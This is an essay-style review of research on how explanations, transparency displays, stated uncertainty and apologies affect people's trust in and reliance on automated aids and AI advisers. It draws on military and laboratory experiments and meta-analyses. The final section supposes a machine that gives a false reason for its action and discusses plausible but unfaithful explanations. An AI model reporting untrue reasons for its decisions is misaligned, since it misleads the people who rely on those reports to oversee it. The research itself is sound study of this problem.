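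But the explanation did not make her reliance more accurate. Suppose she is right on 80 slides in 100 when she works alone. She gains if the explanation persuades her to follow an aid that is right on 90, but loses if the aid is right on only 60, and the students' trust also rose when the aid was less accurate than they were. To do better than simply following or ignoring the aid, she would have to use what she knew about shadows to pick out the slides it was likely to get wrong, which would have been difficult with three-quarters of a second to look at each one.

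The explanation also described how the aid fails in general rather than why it gave a particular answer, so an instructor could have provided it once, before the task began. In this respect the study is more like an experiment on training than one on a machine that explains each decision. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes a similar result by Talone, who trained people to work with a robot that looked for target objects. People who learned how different materials in the surroundings affected the robot relied on it more appropriately and were more likely to accept its judgement where those materials were absent.

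Information about performance can also reduce unjustified distrust. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a review that covers Dzindolet's experiments, reports that underreliance disappeared when participants received continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own, even if they did not see its individual answers. Most students who had seen only a single total at the end still did not choose the aid's answers, so a track record may work better when people can watch it build up. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite work by Bliss on alarms that people had learned to ignore after too many false ones. Telling people how trustworthy the alarm was reduced the problem.

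An error rate can be as incomplete as an explanation. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people worked with an automatic target recogniser, and some learned how often it raised false alarms. They trusted it more than those who weren't told, but their trust was the same whether the false-alarm rate was high or low. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers kept overall reliability the same in both versions, so the recogniser with fewer false alarms missed more targets. For the coastguard officer, though, the two kinds of error have very different consequences, and she would want to know which kind her boat detector tends to make.

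### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, the model of transparency that most military experiments now use. It adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is happening, understands it, and predicts what will happen next. The model divides what a machine could show its operator into three corresponding levels.

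| Level | What the machine shows | Example from the coastal patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, plans and current actions | Turning north to search the next sector |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the limits it is working within | Ice on the direct route; fuel reserve rules out going round to the south |
| 3 | The outcome it expects and how uncertain it is | Arrival nine minutes late with a quarter of the fuel left; moderate confidence in the ice forecast |

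Level 2 is closest to an explanation as defined earlier. Level 3 contains a forecast, which the officer can use without knowing the reasons behind it. Experimenters usually make the levels cumulative, so someone at level 3 also sees the other two. If people do better with all three than with level 1 alone, the improvement may come from the reasons, the forecast, or having more data.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every operator worked with three displays, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels. With more levels on display, operators were better at accepting the agent's first choice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They also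 trusted the agent more, and their workload did not rise.

This is better evidence for explanations than Dzindolet's, because acceptance and rejection both improved. The rise in trust is harder to interpret. People who use all three displays can tell that one shows more, and may rate it higher because it looks more helpful.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators' trust did not rise further when the interface also showed the agent's uncertainty. This need not be a failure, because information about uncertainty should sometimes lower trust. An operator who trusted the agent equally on every occasion would be ignoring that information.

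### Why the extra information helped

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants had to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. The answer depended on what each vehicle could do, how important each capability was, and how conditions affected it. A program recommended one of two plans and was right 75 per cent of the time. The less transparent display showed how the program had weighed the capabilities, while the more transparent one also showed how it had made its calculations. With the more transparent display, participants could check the program's working, and they used its recommendations more accurately.

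Some participants also saw the program's confidence in each recommendation. This made no overall difference to their accuracy. When the displayed confidence was lower, they rejected more of the program's wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones, becoming more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

Explanations have an unusually good chance of helping when a program is right only 75 per cent of the time, but few navies would buy a route planner that was wrong that often. By the rule worked out earlier, if users of a program with 75 per cent accuracy reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones, they do better than they would by accepting every answer. With a program that is right 95 per cent of the time, the rate would have to be more than nineteen times as high. The researchers chose 75 per cent partly because it was above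 the roughly 70 per cent at which people become more likely to rely on automation, and partly because a statistical comparison needs enough mistakes.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people need the machine's recommendation or only the information behind it. They varied the two separately, again with uncrewed vehicles. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to be most useful to people who received no recommendation. Those people seemed to examine the information more closely but got less out of it. A recommendation may help people know where to look, since checking one proposed answer is easier than finding an answer from scratch.

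Extra information also raised trust, lowered reported workload and sped up decisions overall. But it didn't improve people's decisions when they had no recommendation to check. Someone who had measured only trust would have missed this and concluded that the information helped generally.

Results from this kind of task are mixed. In one experiment with a software agent, access to the agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again and left their trust less well matched to the agent. In a second experiment, operators had more information about their surroundings. The agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. An agent's reasoning seems to help less when operators have other ways to see what is going on.

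*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, finds broadly favourable evidence for transparency. It concludes that operators tend to perform better when a machine gives reasons for the actions it proposes. Operators who supervise a machine, respond to it and sometimes take over can also expect better awareness of the situation with no extra workload, provided the display is well designed. The results vary with the task, the type of machine and how much it discloses, and researchers still need to find out which kinds of information are useful. These findings on awareness, workload and performance are a good reason to build such displays, but they do not establish that people need them before they can trust the machine.

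### Reliability with and without reasons

A study has to vary both reasons and track record to compare their effects. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* varied both in an experiment with 193 people, each of whom worked with an adviser that had higher or lower reliability and medium or high transparency. The table shows the averages for each level of reliability and transparency.

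| | Less reliable | More reliable | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct decision, in seconds | 17.2 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Trust | 2.30 | 3.14 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Reliability had a large effect on trust, with a difference of more than one standard deviation at each level of transparency. The researchers detected no effect of transparency on trust, but transparency made decisions more accurate, made correct decisions four and a half seconds faster, and slightly reduced the workload people reported. With more transparency, people with the less reliable adviser rejected less of its good advice, but those with the more reliable one still accepted too many of its mistakes.

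So people can use reasons to make better decisions without trusting the machine more. This result appears to conflict with that of Mercado and colleagues, whose operators trusted a more transparent agent more. The results may differ because Mercado's operators could compare the displays, while each person here saw only one. It may also matter that the least transparent display here already had a medium level of transparency, so the experiment could not test what happens when people go from no reasons to some.

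*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a similar division that Hussein and colleagues found with a simulated swarm of drones. People who trusted the swarm mainly for its reliability relied on it more, while those who trusted it mainly for its transparency were better at rejecting its mistakes. An officer who has seen a month of good flights will probably leave the aircraft alone, which is usually right, but she may need to see its reasons to notice when it is wrong.

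In 2016, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill also varied both ability and explanation, using a simulated robot that scouted buildings and advised participants whether to put on protective gear before going in. The robot generated its explanations automatically from its own decision model. The researchers reported that explanations improved both trust and the team's performance. The performance improvement is more important, since greater trust alone could have harmed the people working with the less able robot.

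Other experiments have changed only reliability, and in these trust often follows the machine's reliability without any explanation. Ross (2008), in a University of Central Florida thesis on simulated search and rescue, found that people adjusted both trust and reliance to how reliable their robot or human teammate was. But people can also adjust their trust in the wrong direction. In one online experiment, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from a program. For some, the program's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 images, yet their trust fell. In a second experiment, the program started at 70 per cent, and trust rose as it improved.

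A bad start may therefore do lasting damage. However, the two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, and nobody told the participants whether they or the program had been right, so they could hardly learn how accurate the program was. An explanation might have helped them, but so might a running score.

Reliance can be slower to change than trust. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each part of the plant by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and one part failed from time to time. Switching between the two was easy, but people rarely did it during a session, even after a failure. Explaining the failure might have changed how they rated the controller without changing whether they used it.

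*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study, describes two opposite effects of a harder task. People may depend on the machine more because they doubt themselves, even when they could do better alone, or they may notice that it is making more mistakes and depend on it less. An explanation that makes a hard case look easy could have either effect.

### Explaining and apologising after a failure

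The researchers told Dzindolet's students why the aid might err. In later experiments the machine itself addressed the participants, usually straight after a mistake. Researchers call this trust repair. Kox, a psychologist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran one such experiment with colleagues in 2021. Participants carried out a mission in a game resembling a first-person shooter, with a software teammate that failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. The teammate then gave an explanation, expressed regret, did both, or did neither.

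Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and it recovered most when the teammate also gave an explanation. An explanation alone was not enough, which is some evidence against the view that people need reasons in order to trust. The result is also a problem for anyone who wants trust to match ability, because an apology gives no information about whether the machine will miss the next enemy. Users will be worse off if an apology restores their trust in a machine that still has the same fault.

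Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, studied how people's trust in a software teammate changes when it expresses uncertainty or apologises. One group of civilians and one of military personnel searched a house in an online simulation with advice from the teammate. Halfway through, the teammate gave wrong advice. Both groups trusted it more when it stated how uncertain it was. Among civilians, wrong advice did less damage to trust if the teammate had expressed uncertainty beforehand, and trust recovered more if it apologised. Neither of these two effects appeared in the military group.

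The effect of stating uncertainty on trust is better justified than the effect of apologizing. Someone who hears that a room is probably safe has been warned, so if the room turns out to be dangerous, she learns less about her robot teammate than if it had said the room was definitely safe. She should still trust the robot less if most of the rooms it calls "probably safe" turn out to be dangerous.

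*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* found that the success of a robot's apologies and denials depended partly on how much of a mind people thought the robot had. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, question the emphasis on repair itself. They argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand, and that the amount it needs changes during a mission. It is sometimes sensible to reduce people's trust because a robot no longer suits the task, or to give the human more control so that the task needs less trust in the robot. If the patrol aircraft has just chosen a bad route through ice, the officer can steer it until it is clear of the ice, so nobody has to restore her confidence in its handling of ice that night.

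### When people and machines share the work

In most of these experiments, a machine gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it. In real teamwork, each may also have to wait for the other or help with something neither can do alone. Verhagen (2026) studied this dependence in simulated rescue tasks for his Delft doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*. He found that the effects of transparency and explanations varied with how much the partners depended on each other. He also found what he calls first evidence that people judge a machine's trustworthiness more accurately when they act jointly with it.

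A plausible reason is that joint work lets people see firsthand how reliably their partner performs, which could reduce the need for explanations. Someone carrying one end of a beam finds out at once when her partner lets go, while someone who receives a report that the robot has cleared a room may not find out for hours whether it did.

Verhagen also looked at firefighting decisions with moral consequences. People preferred to leave less of these decisions to the machine, and they took more moral responsibility on themselves when it explained the possible consequences. That is desirable if they have the power and the time to change the decision. Otherwise, the explanation could leave a firefighter feeling answerable for a choice that the machine effectively made.

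Verhagen's last project was a robot for searching burning buildings. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. His robot proposes its next destination, explains the proposal, and drives there itself. The explanation comes before a short, reversible step, while a firefighter can still refuse the proposal. Verhagen also emphasises training and further work on the software.

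Some of what makes people trust a robot teammate has little to do with the explanations it gives. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, reports that people look for a visible presence, humanlike communication and the ability to learn from feedback. In one study it covers, signs of ability and goodwill predicted whether people did what a software agent asked, while signs of integrity were a weaker predictor. A friendly voice could therefore raise trust as an explanation does, and an experiment cannot separate the two effects if only the machine that explains itself speaks in sentences.

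### From students to operators

Experiments with students can show what explanations cause, because researchers can assign explanations at random. They can also supply counterexamples, such as the Cameron students' initial trust in their aid. However, that trust involved little vulnerability. If a student would get eight of the ten payment slides right and the aid nine, choosing her own answers cost her 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment, 73 undergraduates each made 150 decisions for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, or at most 20 cents a decision.

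Students also lack knowledge that would help them judge an explanation. The coastguard officer rejected a report of ice because she knew the air was twelve degrees. A student would know that sort of fact only if the display supplied it, so experiments with students may understate how much explanations help experts catch mistakes. But an expert may also have no use for an explanation that a student finds revealing.

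The mix of cases also differs. When soldiers appear in half the slides, an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time gives nine real alarms out of ten. If only 10 of every 1,000 radar images contained a boat, the same aid would find nine of them but also report boats in 99 empty images, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. An officer who used that detector for a winter would learn to distrust its alarms, and researchers could not learn much about her trust from a student who saw 200 slides in an afternoon.

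Tiredness is another difference. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a 2025 study of an aid for detecting undersea threats, found that people relied on the aid reasonably well whether or not they were tired. But the aid did not improve their detection or classification of threats when they were alert, and they became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee that a human and a machine will do better together. Short sessions with rested students would not reveal the increased confidence in false alarms.

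Professionals can make the same errors as students. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which pilots received a poor flight plan from an automated aid. Many explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had received no plan. In more recent work, aviators' stated trust in automation did not adequately predict how they used it. They complied with it more when their workload was high, and more readily handed over tasks that involved constant adjustment, such as tracking.

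Real operators are scarce, which makes small effects hard to find. One experiment on a target identification system had only 22 drone operators, eleven using a reliable version and eleven an unreliable one. With groups that small, researchers have a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about 1.25 standard deviations. Reliability can have an effect that big, but transparency usually doesn't. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* planned for an effect on accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations, based on earlier work by the same researchers. An experiment would need about 170 operators to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size between two separate groups.

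In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with a sample of the public on a target identification task in which participants received advice. Cadets have military training and expect to command people who use these systems, so they represent officers better than psychology undergraduates do. But they are still students, and wrong answers in the experiment did not put them in danger.

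## Experiments with AI advisers, and what the pooled studies show

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, set off a surge of research on explanations. Its aim, which Atf and Lewis (2025) quote in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, was to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. "Appropriately" meant that the goal was calibrated trust, not simply more trust. But DARPA also assumed from the start that soldiers would need explainable AI to work well with AI "partners", which was much of what needed testing.

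In their retrospective on the programme, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

Most of the experiments from these years concern advisers, which recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. An adviser is an easier case than an autonomous aircraft because nothing happens if the coastguard officer ignores a recommendation, whereas an aircraft she ignores carries on.

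### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging whether written reviews were favourable and on answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes. The advice helped, but explaining it did not help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

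Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had more success with mazes, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An AI told people which exit a maze led to, and for some of them it also highlighted the route. On hard mazes, people who could see the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a highlighted route runs through a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

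They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes the answer easier to check, but otherwise mainly persuades people to accept the answer.

A simple inequality shows how the same officer could react in opposite ways. Let q be the chance, in her opinion, that the machine is wrong, v the value of catching a mistake, and k the cost of a check. She checks when

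q × v > k

Suppose a user thinks the machine is wrong one time in ten, and she would lose 30 minutes to a mistake. A check is then worth up to three minutes of her time. If it takes five minutes, she won't bother, but she will if an explanation cuts it to one minute. If a check takes only two minutes, she already does it without an explanation. An explanation that sounds competent but doesn't shorten the check might then persuade her that the machine is wrong only one time in twenty. That would make a check worth only a minute and a half, so she would stop checking.

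This fits the results with reviews, where highlighted words show what the AI responded to, but a person still has to read the review to judge whether it is favourable. It also fits *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others saw how it calculated the estimate from the apartment's features. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following it when they should have, and worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. Seeing the calculation let them check the arithmetic, which was not in doubt, but they would have needed to know about apartments to check the price.

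Overreliance cannot depend only on how much effort checking takes, because people also have to think of checking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some people decide before seeing the AI's advice, made others wait for it, and made others ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong answers than people who received advice with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Spillner and colleagues later found that answering first increased overreliance, so this remedy is not dependable either.

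*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the account. In 2022 they asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each page showed the applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for suitability. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience and final grade, had counted for or against the applicant.

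When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were too low as well. In one chart, the final grade counted heavily against an applicant whose CV, on the same page, showed an above-average grade. People who saw the charts kept their own ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, though the researchers had expected people to notice such contradictions and reject the score. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

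Participants with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 out of 5 against 2.58. They did not report trusting it more, even though the explanations changed their reliance on it. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, done after the researchers' planned test of how explanations worked had found nothing, and it needs repeating.

Showing people evidence of a mistake is therefore not enough to make them use it. But the charts may not have made checking easier. Participants had the CV and could judge the applicant from it directly, so comparing the CV with five bars was extra work. A chart that printed each grade beside its bar, with the average for comparison, would have been a better test.

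In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, checking the AI's answers was harder still. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI had been right 98 per cent of the time in tests, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right on only half the cars. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had pushed the AI's answer up or down.

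Someone who knows little about car prices cannot tell whether the AI gave a car's mileage too much weight. The account therefore predicts that these explanations would persuade people without helping them catch mistakes. On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers each. Receiving explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful changes and 0.039 with helpful ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but neither correlation reaches the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people.

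Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from people's opinions of the AI. Participants who found it more transparent tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. When the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful changes. This is consistent with explanations that both inform and persuade. But the researchers did not assign how transparent each participant found the AI, and people who already thought it competent may have described it as transparent for that reason.

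The wider literature gives the account some support. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to make decisions more accurate, and that both very technical and very simple explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They also cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people were more likely to trust automation too much when it was harder to verify. Their selection of studies probably makes the results look worse, since they included only studies of automation bias or overreliance. They also left out conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations.

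The best direct evidence for the account still comes from experiments with mazes, where a person can verify a route with certainty by looking at it. The coastguard officer can check a report of ice almost as easily, but she can't check the aircraft's reason for reporting a boat as easily. The account therefore predicts that reasons like this one will mostly make her more inclined to agree with the aircraft.

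### A correlation from 90 studies

Individual experiments on trust have produced conflicting results, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of an AI system and people's trust in it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

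The studies differed more than the narrow interval suggests, because it measures only how precisely the researchers estimated the average. Atf and Lewis report that chance does not explain 78 per cent of the variation between results, and that the underlying correlations had a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A designer who adds explanations to a new system could therefore expect anything from almost no link with trust to a fairly substantial one.

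Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It later gives the correlation as 0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210 and a z-value (the correlation divided by its standard error) of 7.68. A z-value that low would imply a much wider interval, roughly 0.14 to 0.24. The first set of figures is internally consistent. Atf and Lewis also write that they excluded qualitative studies, but then describe 30 of the 90 as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is hard to see how an interview study could supply a correlation.

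How they chose the studies matters more than these slips. They searched three databases for computer science papers with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords, which gave 1,305 records. This search would miss a paper that used "transparency" or "interpretability" instead of "explainability", or one that measured reliance without mentioning trust. They then discarded studies that did not report the statistics they needed. The remaining 90 are a mixed group, including 17 on data governance and ethics and 18 on interface design.

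A more serious problem is that "explainability" in such studies can mean either whether researchers gave participants an explanation, as in an experiment, or how easy respondents found the system to understand, as in a survey. The car price experiment measured both. Trust in the AI's competence had a correlation of 0.774 with how transparent people found the AI, but only 0.097 with whether they had received explanations.

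The larger figure comes from comparing two sets of answers to the same questionnaire, and anyone who generally liked the AI would have scored higher on both. The smaller figure comes from random assignment, so it is better evidence of what explanations do. If a meta-analysis combines both kinds of correlation, its average depends on how many of each it includes. Atf and Lewis do not report separate results for experiments and surveys. They found little sign that weak results had gone unpublished, but that does not solve the problem of combining the two kinds of study.

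Even a perfect estimate of the correlation could not show whether people need an explanation to trust a machine. In the two invented cases below, each person either trusts a machine or does not, and half have received an explanation.

| | Trust it, of 100 with an explanation | Trust it, of 100 without | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Case B | 8 | 0 | 0.20 |

In Case B, an explanation is a precondition for trust, since nobody trusts the machine without one. Very few people trust it with one either, so the correlation is low. In Case A, 40 people trust the machine without an explanation, so an explanation cannot be a precondition. The correlation is the same in both cases and very close to the one Atf and Lewis found. They are right that a weak correlation makes explainability an unlikely main source of trust, but to test for a precondition, a researcher has to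 check whether people who received no explanation trust the machine.

Those people usually report some trust, and in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues they reported about as much as the people who received explanations. Atf and Lewis also describe a project by Cech and Wagner in Vienna, where residents of a new district helped create a tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed accounts of its data, calculations and limits, but these had little effect on their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company, so their trust was based more on what Lee and See call purpose than on what they call process.

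### What explanations add to accuracy

Pooled studies of performance avoid the difficulties of measuring trust because they count correct answers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all using tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. It compared people who received AI advice and explanations with people who had no help, and with people who received AI advice alone.

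The results are given in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be combined. Explained advice raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with similar advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). On a task where people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, those gains would be about 6 points and 1 point. Most of the gain over no help therefore comes from the advice itself.

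The smaller figure comes from 7,706 participants, and single experiments are rarely large enough to detect an effect of that size. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. With 100 in each, about one experiment in four would find lower accuracy with explanations by chance, even if explanations helped by 0.09. Chance may therefore account for some of the conflict between studies, without any theory about when explanations work. When Haag removed the five most unusual of his 68 comparisons, the share of variation beyond chance fell from 50 to 15 per cent and the average hardly changed. Removing unusual results always makes the rest agree better, but a fall that large suggests that most of the studies measured similar small effects.

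The true gain may be smaller still. Haag and an assistant rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that faults in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common faults were failing to describe how the researchers had assigned people to groups and excluding many participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
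| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15 that includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. In the comparison with unaided people, studies with a low risk of bias reported the larger gains instead. Haag was lenient in rating a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance, because without such a plan it is difficult to tell whether researchers reported only their best results.

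The kind of explanation made no reliable difference, as the gaps between kinds were small enough to be chance. Explanations that showed which features had influenced the answer raised accuracy by 0.11, and comparisons with similar cases raised it by 0.07. Explanations of what would have had to change for the AI to answer differently had an effect of −0.02. Haag suggests that an explanation's value depends on how well it fits the task, and the checking-cost account would lead to a similar conclusion. The same kind of chart might help an officer check a route through ice but not help her price a car. Haag did not sort the studies by how much easier the explanations made it to check an answer, so his figures cannot test that account directly.

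Average accuracy can stay the same even when people's decisions change a lot. Under the rule in the 100-case example, an explanation that makes people accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones leaves their score unchanged, so Haag's analysis would show no effect. His results also leave open whether explanations save time or help people learn. He excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, and some of those were about learning. But his results make it hard to argue that advice with an explanation generally improves accuracy on tasks of this kind much more than advice alone.

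### Stated uncertainty instead of reasons

An adviser can also report how likely it is to be wrong without giving reasons. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions and marks 80 answers as sure and 20 as doubtful. It gets 76 of the sure ones and 12 of the doubtful ones right, for a total of 88. If the officer looks up only the doubtful ones and gets 16 right, the total rises to 92. She makes 20 checks instead of 100, and she doesn't need to know why those answers were marked doubtful. In terms of the earlier inequality, the marks indicate when q is high.

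This works only if the machine expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. If it marks its mistakes as certain, she will check other answers instead. Language models often state wrong answers confidently.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They had 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They fixed the model's answers in advance so that four were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before they decided.

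One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
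|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step of reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Shading words to mark the model's uncertainty made people agree with it more often. Without any display, participants accepted 83 per cent of right answers and 52 per cent of wrong ones. With shaded words, the figures were 89 and 57 per cent. Half the model's answers were wrong, so the extra wrong answers people accepted nearly cancelled out the extra right ones. The red shading may have suggested that the unshaded words were safe, though the experiment cannot show this. The probability that a model chooses a particular word is also a poor guide to whether its claim is true, since that probability may be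 low only because the same fact can be put another way.

By contrast, participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps followed links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34. One explanation, based on the checking-cost account, is that the diagram looked like an easier way to check the answer than a search. One participant wrote that there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. But the scores in the diagram came from the model itself, so they were not an independent check on its answer.

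Participants who used the diagram searched more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, while the group with no display showed no such difference. Those who used the diagram also became less confident in their own answers, which was reasonable because about a third of those answers were wrong. But they did not finish faster, and the searches they skipped may not have been much use. One participant reported verifying everything carefully, felt very confident, and got half the questions right.

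People's confidence in the model's answers was about the same in all four groups, at roughly 3.5 out of 5. Every group, including the one with no uncertainty display, also saw the model's reasoning, so the experiment tested uncertainty only as an addition to reasons. Testing whether it can replace them would require a group that saw only the answer and its score. Villavicencio and colleagues also calculated uncertainty differently for each display, because no existing method suits words, arguments and whole answers alike. Some of the differences between the groups may therefore come from how the scores were calculated rather than from the amount of detail.

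Other experiments they cite suggest that wording matters. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Metzger and colleagues reduced excessive trust by adding plain warnings about what language models cannot do. In a study by He and colleagues, seeing the steps of a language model's work made people more critical but also overloaded them, and their results did not improve.

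Some of the people Haag counted as receiving advice alone also saw the AI's confidence in each answer. In those studies, explanations had to improve on advice that already came with a confidence level, which may be part of the reason they added so little in his pooled figures.

Stated uncertainty can save a coastguard officer from having to assess the machine's reasons, but only if its scores have a track record. She can often judge a reason from what she already knows, as she did with the report of ice at twelve degrees, but she cannot tell from one report whether a boat detector's 70 per cent confidence is accurate. Someone has to collect a few hundred reports with that score and check whether about 70 in every 100 were really boats.

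## Tests of whether a machine's explanation is true

Anyone can check a boat detector's stated confidence by counting how many of its reports turned out to be boats. A reason is harder to check, because a machine can choose a good route and give a false reason for it. Suppose the patrol aircraft reports that it turned north to avoid ice, but its software turns north whenever the wind is from the west. On the next icy night the wind is from the east. The officer remembers the report and doesn't intervene, expecting the aircraft to avoid the ice, and it flies into the icing cloud.

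The experiments described so far measured how people respond to explanations, so they could not have exposed a false report like this one. To find out whether an explanation is true, researchers have to test the machine instead of its user.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which accurately represents how the machine reached its decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the machine is wrong and the explanation is untrue. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst case for a judge who uses a risk score, because she would treat a convincing story as the real basis of the score.

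People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to how a machine works by reading it, however carefully. Anyone who could would already understand the machine and not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

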